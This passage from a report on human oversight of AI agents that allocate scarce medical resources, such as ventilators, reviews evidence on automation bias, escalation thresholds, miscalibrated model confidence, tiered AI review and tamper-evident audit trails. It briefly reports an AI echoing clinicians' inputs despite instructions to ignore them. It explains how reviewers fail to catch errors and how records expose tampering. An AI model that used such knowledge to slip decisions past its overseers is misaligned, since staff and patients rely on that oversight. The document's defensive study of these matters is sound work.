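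An agency could pass all five tests on paper and still get little real oversight. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people cannot reliably do the oversight assigned to them. It also argues that the policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty or controversial algorithms, which look acceptable because a human is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. Oversight is harder still because overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Green said in remarks quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

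Green would move the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that case and reject it. For the hub, this would mean testing officers with the agent before the crisis, instead of assuming that conscientious officers will cope.

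Accepting this remedy doesn't require accepting that people can't oversee algorithms. In the trials, results were mixed on how well people do it.

### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested for it in 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were sound for half the physicians, but for the other half they contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

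Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given partly faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The faulty advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if those cases account for the whole difference, scores on them fell by about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

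The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect a lack of helpful advice in the three faulty cases rather than harm from being misled. The trial shows that physicians often failed to make up for bad advice, but not that they would have done better alone.

Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error, and her colleagues have replied that bad information from any source would do this. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) offers some support for their view. It describes a randomized study in which internal medicine specialists adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them.

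The reply is a good reason not to think that people over-trust only AI, but it does little to support the claim that the officer is in control. The officer's job is to catch errors, and hospital C is no better off if people miss a colleague's errors as well as a machine's. An agent that serves a whole region can also repeat the same mistake at every hospital, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads one team at a time.

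Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, but apparently not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A reliable allocation agent would build trust in the same way by being right for its first few weeks.

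Other experiments have found a much smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found that AI improved performance overall and that automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few instances to tell. It did seem to make the resulting errors worse, which could cause deaths in a crisis, when time is short.

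### Labels that outlast the evidence

Those participants all judged cases without finding out what happened to the patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from outcomes, in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

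The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, but physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct rating was therefore zero, but the physicians' ratings were still 67.6 and 47.2.

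Physicians who know nothing about a disease and have no reason to think a classification is untested may be sensible to follow it. Vinas and colleagues concede this. They also recruited their participants online and gave them none of the patient history a doctor would have in practice. The physicians' effectiveness ratings are harder to excuse, because each physician had just seen 60 outcomes.

Rationing would make this kind of learning even harder. A doctor in the experiment could treat a "less sensitive" patient and see what happened. In a shortage, low-priority patients mostly go untreated, so staff rarely see the recoveries that would show that a label was wrong.

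### Nurses who did better with a tool

Evidence from a working emergency department, rather than written cases, points the other way. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of an AI triage tool that was not a language model. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

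This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that people and algorithms can't work together, and it involves triage, which is closer to rationing than diagnosis is. It is a weaker reply to Green, because nurses can do better with a good tool while still missing most of its mistakes, as long as the tool is right often enough to outweigh them. A hospital would have to look separately at the patients the tool got wrong to know whether its nurses were overseeing it.

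### Seeing the AI's answer first

In Vinas's experiments, the label always came before the decision, so they can't show whether deciding first would have helped. A study led by Orson Xu, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, did look at order. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation cut the public's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were noticeably more likely to defer to it.

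*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that clinicians did worse when they saw an AI's analysis before answering. The trial gave 70 US clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The 3-point difference between 85% and 82% wasn't statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

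The two results are probably consistent. Everett's AI scored 87% on its own, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. Deference does the most harm when the AI is wrong, and an average over mostly correct advice hides that harm. Xu's finding seems more relevant to an officer whose job is to catch bad proposals.

### When the agent is more accurate than its overseer

People may override AI too much as well as too little. In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors warn that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects it will tend to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their case. They cite a review of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, in which combining humans and AI helped when the human was better than the AI but hurt when the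 AI was better. They also point out that people, especially experts, often reject algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate.

The arithmetic behind the objection is simple:

gain from review = (error rate × share of errors corrected) − (success rate × share of correct decisions spoiled)

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an agent's errors and spoils 5% of its correct decisions. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, review adds 10 points of accuracy and removes 4, for a net gain of 6. If the agent is wrong only 5% of the time, the same reviewer adds 2.5 points and removes 4.75, for a net loss of 2.25. A reviewer can be both too trusting and too stubborn, missing some real errors while overriding some correct decisions.

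Current systems are already accurate enough to raise this issue. In one study the essay cites, Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator diagnosed 56 difficult cases and was correct about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case, according to Medical Economics. The physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital. Even so, a physician working alone who disagrees with such a system on a hard case should probably defer to it, unless the physician has information the system lacks.

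The evidence that reviewers do harm is less settled than the essay suggests. Most of it comes from simulated cases, as the essay admits, and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. In one of the essay's starker comparisons, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, against 76% for physicians using it. Everett and colleagues tested their redesigned system with the same cases and scoring, and physicians came within 2 to 5 points of the AI's average. Some of that improvement may come from physicians' greater familiarity with AI by then. They still didn't beat the AI, but much of the original gap seems to have come from how they used it.

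A more basic problem is that rationing, unlike diagnosis, requires a value judgment. A diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of who else is ill. How to split 20 ventilators depends partly on facts, such as how many patients each hospital has, and partly on how to weigh the hospitals' claims. An agent may predict survival far better than any officer, but that gives it no greater authority to decide whether survival should count for more than equal shares. If the officer changes the split because it breaks the protocol, there is no single correct split that would show the change to be a mistake.

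The objection does have merit on the factual part. An officer who cuts A's share by one machine on a hunch about survival rates will probably do harm. The hub could ask officers who change a plan to name either a fact the agent lacked or a clause of the protocol it broke. An officer could give "C has just told me it needs 12" as a reason, but not a bad feeling about hospital A. This should reduce how often officers spoil good decisions without stopping them from correcting bad ones, though nobody seems to have tested it in allocation.

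### Measures with evidence behind them

General warnings about AI may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments with fictional tissue samples in which a warning made people adopt less of the AI's bias. But the physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial did worse with faulty advice despite 20 hours of training, so a case-specific warning is probably more useful.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a behavioral nudge in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, which the researchers got by averaging the assessments of three other language models.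 This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The effect could be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Still, it is direct evidence that oversight can improve when physicians are shown which recommendations need closer checking.

A light like this fails when the other models make the same mistake as the first. This is a particular danger with ethical judgements, on which Mugu's three models agreed with one another much more than with the doctors. The software could flag the hub's stale data without a second model, by showing C's figure in red whenever it was more than an hour old.

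Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's has the clearest support, though the best test of it involved trainee teachers. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), students chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI recommendations were sound and half contained a plausible error. When the advice was misleading, students who had committed to an answer first had nearly twice the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right (an odds ratio of 1.9). With sound advice they did slightly worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment wasn't designed to rule out a small loss, so judging first may reduce accuracy slightly when the agent is right and improve it substantially when the agent is wrong.

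Answering first also takes time. In Everett's trial, clinicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers removed participants who had not followed the instructions. An officer with one regional split to approve can spare a minute, but a nurse with hundreds of patients can't do so for each one, so a hospital would have to choose which cases to handle this way.

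At the hub, the officer would write down three numbers, and ideally phone hospital C, before opening the agent's proposal. The agent shouldn't receive those numbers until it has finished its own. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's lists of diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it hadn't been given them, and in 48% when it had, even though its instructions told it to disregard them. If an officer typed in "9, 6, 5" and got the same split back, the agent might only be repeating the officer's numbers.

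## When a decision must go to a person

Staff reviewing an agent that makes 60 decisions an hour can't first work out their own answer to each one, so their agency must choose in advance which decisions the agent has to hand over. An *escalation threshold* is the point at which the agent must pass a decision to a person before acting.

An agency can use a fixed trigger or a risk threshold to determine which decisions go to a person. A fixed trigger sends every decision of a certain kind, however confident the agent is. A risk threshold sends a decision when an error is likely and harmful enough to justify a reviewer's time. The research on both consists of mathematical models, exam questions, written cases and projections from older triage tools. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule during real rationing.

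### Decisions that always need a person

Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, propose that hospitals define when a human must intervene, for instance before a high-risk treatment or an irreversible outcome, and record who did so. They mention withdrawing ventilators during COVID-19 as the kind of judgement that agents may eventually face. The article does not test its proposals, and "high-risk" could describe nearly every decision in a crisis. A hub or triage team would need narrower triggers that ordinary software can detect.

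| Trigger | How software could detect it | Why a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a ventilator | The order names a patient who is already on one | The patient will probably die, and staff must explain the decision to the family |
| Departing from the protocol | A formula applied to the same facts gives a different answer | The agent has no authority to change the rules |
| Stale or conflicting data | A figure is more than an hour old, or two records disagree | A phone call may settle the matter |
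| Near tie | The gap between two candidates is smaller than the score's margin of error | The score can't really separate them |
| Irreversible step | The order is on a list of actions that staff can't undo | Nobody can correct a mistake afterwards |

The first trigger is practical. On the worst day of the New York simulation, 29 patients went without a ventilator, and reviewing all of them at six minutes each would take about three hours of staff time.

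Near ties could be much more common, since rules like New York's put most patients into one broad band. A lottery can settle exact ties without a reviewer, so the trigger should cover only close calls that the protocol treats as clear. The hub would face such a call if hospital C's need rose to 12. The proportional shares would then be 7.78, 5.56 and 6.67 ventilators. The hospitals would first receive 7, 5 and 6, and the two left over would go to A and C, which have the largest fractions. B's fraction would be only a ninth of a ventilator smaller than C's.

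The agent should not judge whether a trigger applies. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) treats mandatory approval and interruption as constraints on execution that an agent cannot bypass. Under such a constraint, the hub's warehouse software would reject any order the officer has not released, whatever the model has written.

### Deriving the risk threshold

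Fixed triggers miss the decision that looks routine and is wrong. To catch some of those, an agency can compare what a review is likely to prevent with what it costs. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong decision goes ahead.
- *d* is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer would correct.
- *c* is the cost of the review, including the harm from delay.

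On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*. The agent should therefore escalate when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

and the threshold, *p*\*, is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal:

*p*\* = *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*)

Suppose a loss of 100 stands for one avoidable death. A review whose delay raises a patient's risk of death by three percentage points then adds an expected loss of 3. If the reviewer corrects 60% of errors, the threshold for review is a chance of error of 3 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or 5%. If a longer queue doubles the loss from delay to 6, the threshold rises to 10%. For a box of masks, where an error causes a loss of 4 and the delay a loss of 3, the threshold is 125%, so no one should review that decision.

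A weaker reviewer also raises the threshold. If automation bias or exhaustion cuts *d* from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%, and the agent acts alone more often because its reviewer has become worse at the job. Raising the threshold makes correct use of the reviewer's time, but it is a perverse safety policy. An agency that finds *d* falling should improve the reviews or take powers away from the agent.

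The formula also assumes that reviewers never spoil a good decision. If they spoil a share *s* of the correct ones, and each does as much harm as a missed error, the threshold becomes

*p*\* = (*c* + *s* × *L*) ÷ ((*d* + *s*) × *L*)

With *s* at 5% and the other numbers unchanged, this is 8 ÷ 65, or about 12%. That is more than double the original 5%, so agencies should measure how often their reviewers make things worse.

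### From refusing to deferring

Chow's rule, from 1970, applies the same basic idea to programs that classify things, such as printed letters, and may decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule's general form, in which the program should decline when the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for declining. The threshold above reduces to this rule when the reviewer is perfect (*d* = 1).

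*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a case with two possible labels and a penalty of 0.2 for declining to answer. The program answers when it gives either label a probability above 80%, and whether that probability is 88% or 96% makes no difference. Likewise, an allocation agent only has to estimate whether its chance of error is above or below 5%. But that may still mean telling a 4% risk from a 6% one, which is a fine distinction for any forecaster.

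Chow's rule does not account for what happens after the program declines. A newer approach, called learning to defer, trains a system on past cases and the experts' decisions about them, so that it learns where the human does better. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this research pairs one model with one human and learns the rule in advance from labelled data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) names medical triage as a possible use, but its analysis does not cover experts whose behaviour or availability changes. Reviewers in a disaster get more tired every night. Few agencies have any labelled rationing decisions, so an agency would probably have to estimate *d* from rehearsals.

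### Sixty decisions and twenty reviews

Two reviewers who take six minutes per decision can complete 20 reviews an hour. If the agent makes 60 decisions in that hour, at least 40 go ahead unreviewed. Decisions that meet a fixed trigger take up some of the 20 reviews, and the rest should go to the decisions where a minute of review prevents the most harm. The invented cases below all use a *d* of 0.6.

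| Decision | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Minutes to review | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one sedative for another | 30% | 5 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Transfer a patient to another hospital | 20% | 50 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Choose who gets a free ventilator | 8% | 100 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.80 |

Ranking these decisions only by the chance of error would reverse the order in which they should be reviewed. An agent that escalates the decisions it is least sure about could use up its reviewers' hour on decisions about sedatives.

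Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, also account for the queue for human review. In their model, a system receives a language model's answer and a measure of its confidence, then either accepts the answer or sends the question to a human expert. Each waiting question adds a penalty in every round. They prove that the best policy sends a question to an expert only when the expected penalty for an error exceeds the penalty for the review plus the penalty for the delay it causes to later questions. As the backlog grows, the system accepts less reliable answers. Their test queue held eight questions, and once it was full the system had to accept every answer. They assume that the experts are always right, so the model probably overstates the value of sending questions to them.

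It makes sense to accept more risk when reviewers are busy, but people may not notice how much more they are accepting. Suppose every wrong decision causes a loss of 100 and the chances of error are spread evenly from 0% to 15%. At 60 decisions an hour, the reviewers see the riskiest third, so the cut-off is 10%, twice what the formula recommended, and about two wrong decisions an hour go out unreviewed. If the crisis worsens and the agent makes 120 decisions an hour, the cut-off rises to 12.5% and about six wrong decisions an hour go out unreviewed. The unreviewed errors have tripled while the number of decisions has only doubled, but the reviewers are as busy as before and their screen looks the same.

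An agency could prevent this by capping the cut-off. With a cap of 10%, 40 decisions in the busier hour would need review, but reviewers would have time for only 20. The software would alert a named manager, who could call in two more reviewers, slow the agent down or openly accept a higher limit. Standards slipped without any declaration in most US states during the pandemic, and an automatic cut-off with no cap could let that happen several times a night.

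### When nobody answers

Some escalated decisions will get no reply, because the reviewer is asleep, in surgery or cut off by a dead phone line. The agent then needs a default, which can be to wait, to follow the protocol, or to act and notify someone afterwards.

Waiting for a person to decide leaves resources where they are, which favours patients who already have them. That is a sensible default when the decision is whether to withdraw a ventilator, since reallocating ventilators probably saved no lives in the New York simulation. But waiting is the worst choice when a patient can't breathe and a ventilator is sitting unused.

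Following the protocol suits that second case if the data are complete, because it is predictable and a committee has already approved the rule. It doesn't help when the agent escalated because the protocol had no answer or a figure was missing.

When a person's reply is late, the fastest option is for the agent to act and notify staff. This suits steps that staff can reverse, such as moving a crate of masks. But it also shifts the person from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring them (on the loop), without anyone deciding on that change. An agency that applied it to every late reply would have the least human control at the height of the crisis, when most replies are late.

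No experiment seems to have compared these defaults in rationing. The sensible approach is to choose a default for each type of decision beforehand, based mainly on whether staff could undo a mistake. The proposal to treat urgent patients provisionally during an appeal follows the same logic.

### Why the chance of error is hard to know

The agent's own confidence can supply *p* only if the agent is well *calibrated*, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent reports 95% confidence, it is wrong one time in 20.

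In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the right answer to each question with the option "insufficient information".

| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Chose "insufficient information" once the right answer was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% |
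| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% |

GPT-4o's estimates put its chance of error at 9% on the average question, but the true figure was 22%. If decisions went to a person only when the estimated chance of error exceeded 10%, a typical decision would have stayed with the model.

GPT-5's confidence was close to its accuracy on the ordinary questions, but it rarely chose "insufficient information" when it should have. The test was a little unfair, because the altered questions still contained enough information and lacked only the correct option. A model that knew the answer might reasonably have objected to the wording of "insufficient information". GPT-5 did become less sure on these questions, with an average confidence of 69%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also found that warnings about incomplete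 details barely changed any model's confidence, but the warnings removed nothing from the questions, so a model that ignored them wasn't necessarily wrong. The bigger worry is that GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19% of the altered questions, compared with 3% of the originals.

Newer models can be better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 non-medical questions, some impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that says 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and the one human volunteer scored 0.105. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25%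 confidence would give 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst score, 0.367, came from one of Google's newest models in the test, so a hospital can't assume that a recent model is well calibrated.

Another way to estimate *p* is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Saketos and colleagues did this with small open models, asking each question 20 times. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, that answer was right 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another, so the models sometimes repeated the same mistake all 20 times.

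*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when a program estimates its confidence from data and the estimate is inexact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. For an allocation agent, that could mean a lower threshold for refusing a patient a bed than for granting one, if tests showed that the agent was more overconfident about refusals.

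A crisis can make an agent's estimate of its own error rate wrong, even if it was accurate the week before. Suppose an agent errs on 3% of complete records and 20% of incomplete ones. If a tenth of records are incomplete, its overall error rate is 4.7%, just below the 5% threshold. If half are incomplete after an earthquake, the rate rises to 11.5%. An agent that still reported its old average would escalate nothing. This is a good reason to have a fixed trigger for missing or stale data that doesn't depend on the agent's own error estimate.

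The agency may not find out, either. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system receives the right answer only for questions it deferred. If a few early successes push its estimated accuracy too high for one kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and gets no feedback on its failures. They address this by starting from a pessimistic estimate of accuracy and relaxing it as evidence comes in. On the medical questions, a system that took the agreement score at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best method.

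Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would not measure moral uncertainty. Under the agreement method, models that nearly always chose a lottery for the kidney would count as almost certain, although most people chose differently. Repeating the question can't show which answer a hospital should adopt. When the protocol doesn't settle a question of value, a person should make the decision, even if the agent's confidence is 99%.

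### Tiers of AI agents before a person

Human reviewers are scarce, so other AI agents could do the first checks. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. One agent picks the specialities that a case needs, such as pharmacy or cardiology, and another assigns an agent for each speciality to one of three tiers. Each specialist agent reports a level of risk, its confidence in that assessment, its reasons and whether to escalate. One agent's request is enough to send the case towards the next tier, although the higher tier can send it back. A final agent combines the opinions, and the system can also ask for a human reviewer.

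Kim and colleagues report that their system scored highest on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. On the triage benchmark, it scored 62.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57.1% for the next-best method and 53.2% for the model on its own. With OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, its lead over the next-best method fell from 4.9 points to 1.8. The triage cases are also used to steer models towards a medic's values, so a correct answer is one that matches a specified set of priorities. The 62% score is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would sort patients.

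Removing the first tier's agents lowered safety more than removing any other tier's, and putting the strongest model there worked almost as well as using it everywhere. This makes sense because a specialist at the top can't correct a case that is never escalated. Using a cheap model to decide what to escalate is therefore probably the wrong way for an agency to save money.

The system escalated cases to human review more often when the last agent was more confident. Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but the agents were reporting confidence in their risk assessments, and an agent can be very sure that a case is dangerous. A rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have missed many of these.

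Six doctors also worked through 20 triage scenarios. The system got 8 right by itself and 12 after it received the doctors' feedback, which corrected four errors and introduced none. Correcting four of the 12 original errors gives a rough value of one-third for *d*. With a loss of 100 and a review cost of 3, the threshold would be 9%. But with only 12 errors, the true *d* could easily be anywhere from 10% to 65%. The doctors averaged 51.8% when they answered alone, so their review was far from authoritative. They agreed moderately well about which cases needed a human, but hardly at all about whether the system's recommendations were appropriate.

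### Missed patients and false alarms

Escalating more cases to a person catches more errors but also wastes more time. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how this trade-off might affect emergency departments. The paper reviews 27 studies of digital triage and pools four, published between 2018 and 2021, that tested machine-learning tools rather than language models. Given one patient who became critically ill and one who did not, the tools rated the first as riskier about 87% of the time, compared with 74–80% for conventional triage in the same studies.

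Ranking patients accurately by risk isn't enough to set the threshold for escalation. A tool that halved all its risk estimates would rank patients just as well but escalate far fewer of them at the same threshold. The studies seldom reported calibration, and only one of the 14 prediction-model studies had a low risk of bias.

Ashour and colleagues therefore calculated scenarios from the studies that did report results at a set threshold. They project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases per 10,000 visits and 45 to 120 additional false escalations. These outcomes have not been observed, and where a study gave no rate of critical illness, they generally assumed 5–10%.

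At six minutes each, the false escalations would take between 4.5 and 12 hours of reviewers' time, which seems reasonable for finding even a dozen critically ill patients. The threshold formula supports a more cautious conclusion. In the least favourable combination, staff carry out 132 extra reviews to find 12 missed patients. If they act correctly on 60% of those patients, and each correct action prevents a loss of 100, the reviews prevent a total loss of 720. They are worthwhile as long as each review causes a loss of less than about 5.5. The original estimate of 3 is well below that limit, but the doubled estimate of 6 exceeds it. The same tool, at the same setting, could therefore help on an ordinary night and do harm when the queue is long. In the most favourable combination, 83 reviews find 38 patients, and the reviews are worthwhile even if each causes a loss of 27.

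### Triggers and thresholds for the ventilator plan

The hub's proposal of 9, 6 and 5 meets the trigger for stale data because hospital C's figure is six hours old, so it goes to the officer regardless of the agent's reported confidence. The risk threshold would probably require a review too. If figures this old lead to a wrong split one time in five, and a wrong split causes a loss of 100, a review prevents an expected loss of 12 and adds a loss of 3. If C's data had been fresh and the chance of error only 2%, a review would have prevented an expected loss of 1.2, less than the 3 it adds, and a quick look before release would have been enough.

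The escalation message should state the problem. For example, it could tell the officer that C last reported six hours ago, show how the split would change if C's need had risen or fallen, and include C's phone number. An officer who sees only "Please approve 9, 6, 5" may approve the split without checking it.

If the officer doesn't reply within, say, 20 minutes, the hub can combine two of the defaults. It sends A, B and C the 8, 5 and 3 ventilators that are safe to release whatever C needs, and holds the other four while the software tries a second officer and hospital C. This wait also needs a limit, because ventilators in a warehouse help nobody. If C still hasn't replied after two hours, the hub sends one more to A, one to B and two to C, which completes the original 9, 6 and 5 split based on the last available figures.

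## What an audit trail must record and what it can prove

A week after the shortage, the managers of hospital C might ask why it got five ventilators for 12 patients. The delivery totals can't explain this, because they would be 9, 6 and 5 whether the officer checked the plan carefully, released it after a glance, or never replied and left the software to complete the order by default.

*Auditability* is an outsider's ability to reconstruct a decision, including the facts the agent had, the rule in force, what the agent proposed and what people did next. The outsider works from an *audit trail*, a time-ordered record of all this. A hub can have logs, explanations and transparency without being auditable. A log lists events but may omit the ones that matter. An explanation gives reasons for a decision, but they may be wrong. Transparency is openness about how a system works in general, so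 a hub could publish its whole protocol and still be unable to show which figures it used for a particular decision.

Ye and colleagues treat auditability as a main criterion for evaluating an L3 agent, but nobody seems to have tested whether an outsider can reconstruct a real rationing decision from an agent's records. The evidence comes from technical standards, software designs and experiments on related tasks.

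### The record for the ventilator plan

The table shows a completed record for one version of the hub's case, in which C's need had risen from 8 to 12 and the officer released the plan unchanged. The times and the confidence figure are invented.

| Field | Entry | What an outsider could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and timestamps | A: 14, count at 07:40. B: 10, count at 07:45. C: 8, count at 02:00. Agent read all three at 08:00 | How old each figure was |
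| Protocol version | Version 3, shares in proportion to requests | Whether the split followed the rule in force |
| Model version and instructions | Exact release of the model and full text of its instructions | Which system to test afterwards |
| Tool calls | One stock query (answer: 20) and one query per hospital | What the agent looked up and what it never checked |
| Options considered | 9, 6, 5; also 8, 5, 7 if C needs 12, and 10, 7, 3 if C needs 4 | Whether the agent had worked out how much depended on C's figure |
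| Stated reasons | "In proportion to the latest requests" | What to check against the data and the rule |
| Confidence | 96% | Whether the agent's estimates are reliable over many decisions |
| Approver | Duty officer, opened the plan at 08:02:10 and released it at 08:02:19 | Who decided, and how long they took |
| Override and reason | None | Whether anyone changed the plan, and why |
| Action | 9, 6 and 5 left the warehouse at 08:20 | Whether the warehouse sent what the officer released |
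| Outcome | At 14:00, C has 12 patients in need and five new machines | Whether the plan met the need |

The two times for C in the first row show that its data was stale. If the record held only the time when the agent read the figures, all three would look equally fresh. An outsider can also put C's true need of 12 into the rule in the second row and get 8, 5 and 7, which shows that C received two fewer machines because the agent used the old figure.

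The officer had the plan open for nine seconds, which is too short for a phone call. This looks careless unless the officer followed good practice by phoning C before opening the plan. The hub should therefore record phone calls as well as clicks.

The confidence figure means little in a single case, but it becomes useful when reviewers can compare hundreds of such figures with the outcomes.

An agent that works for many hours also needs an audit entry each time its software condenses the text it is working from. The software does this when the text grows too long, and a rule or a patient's identifier can disappear in the process. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording which rules and identifiers survived each condensation, with a pointer to the full transcript. Without that record, an auditor might assume that the agent still had an instruction at 06:00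 because it had received it at midnight.

### Formats that hospitals already have

A hub could use existing formats for some of this. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data published by the organisation HL7, has separate formats for events and for the origins of information. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* defines an event entry that covers who did what, where, when and why. *Provenance* describes how a piece of information came to be in its current state. At the hub, an AuditEvent would record that the agent read C's figure at 08:00, and a Provenance entry would record that a nurse at C had counted the patients at 02:00.

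An AuditEvent has one field for when something happened and another for when someone recorded it, but only the second is required. If the nurse counted at 02:00 and entered the number at 08:00, an entry with only the later time would meet the standard and make a six-hour-old count look new. The hub should require both times. It would also need its own field for what happened to patients, because the standard's "outcome" only covers whether the event succeeded, such as whether an order went through.

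HL7 expects every system involved in an event to write its own entry, so duplicates are normal, but missing or conflicting entries are a warning sign. If the warehouse has a record of a dispatch and the agent's software has no matching order, someone should investigate.

HL7 is also drafting rules for AI. Its *AI Transparency on FHIR*, which went to ballot in January 2026, requires a label on any record that an AI system produced or changed. Details of the model, its input and its output go in an optional Provenance entry, so a missing entry does not show that no AI was involved. HL7 has since posted drafts that add a way to convey the model's confidence. The optional entry is the part that matters for rationing, because from the label alone C's managers would learn only that an AI system had contributed to the plan, which they probably knew, and not why they got five machines.

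### How a hash chain exposes changes

A complete record is of little use if somebody can edit it undetected after a patient dies. An employee who wanted to protect the hub could change C's 02:00 to 07:00. A *hash chain* makes such a change detectable.

The chain relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, builds its chain like this:

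1. The software gives each new entry the next number in the sequence.
2. It copies the digest of the previous entry into the new one.
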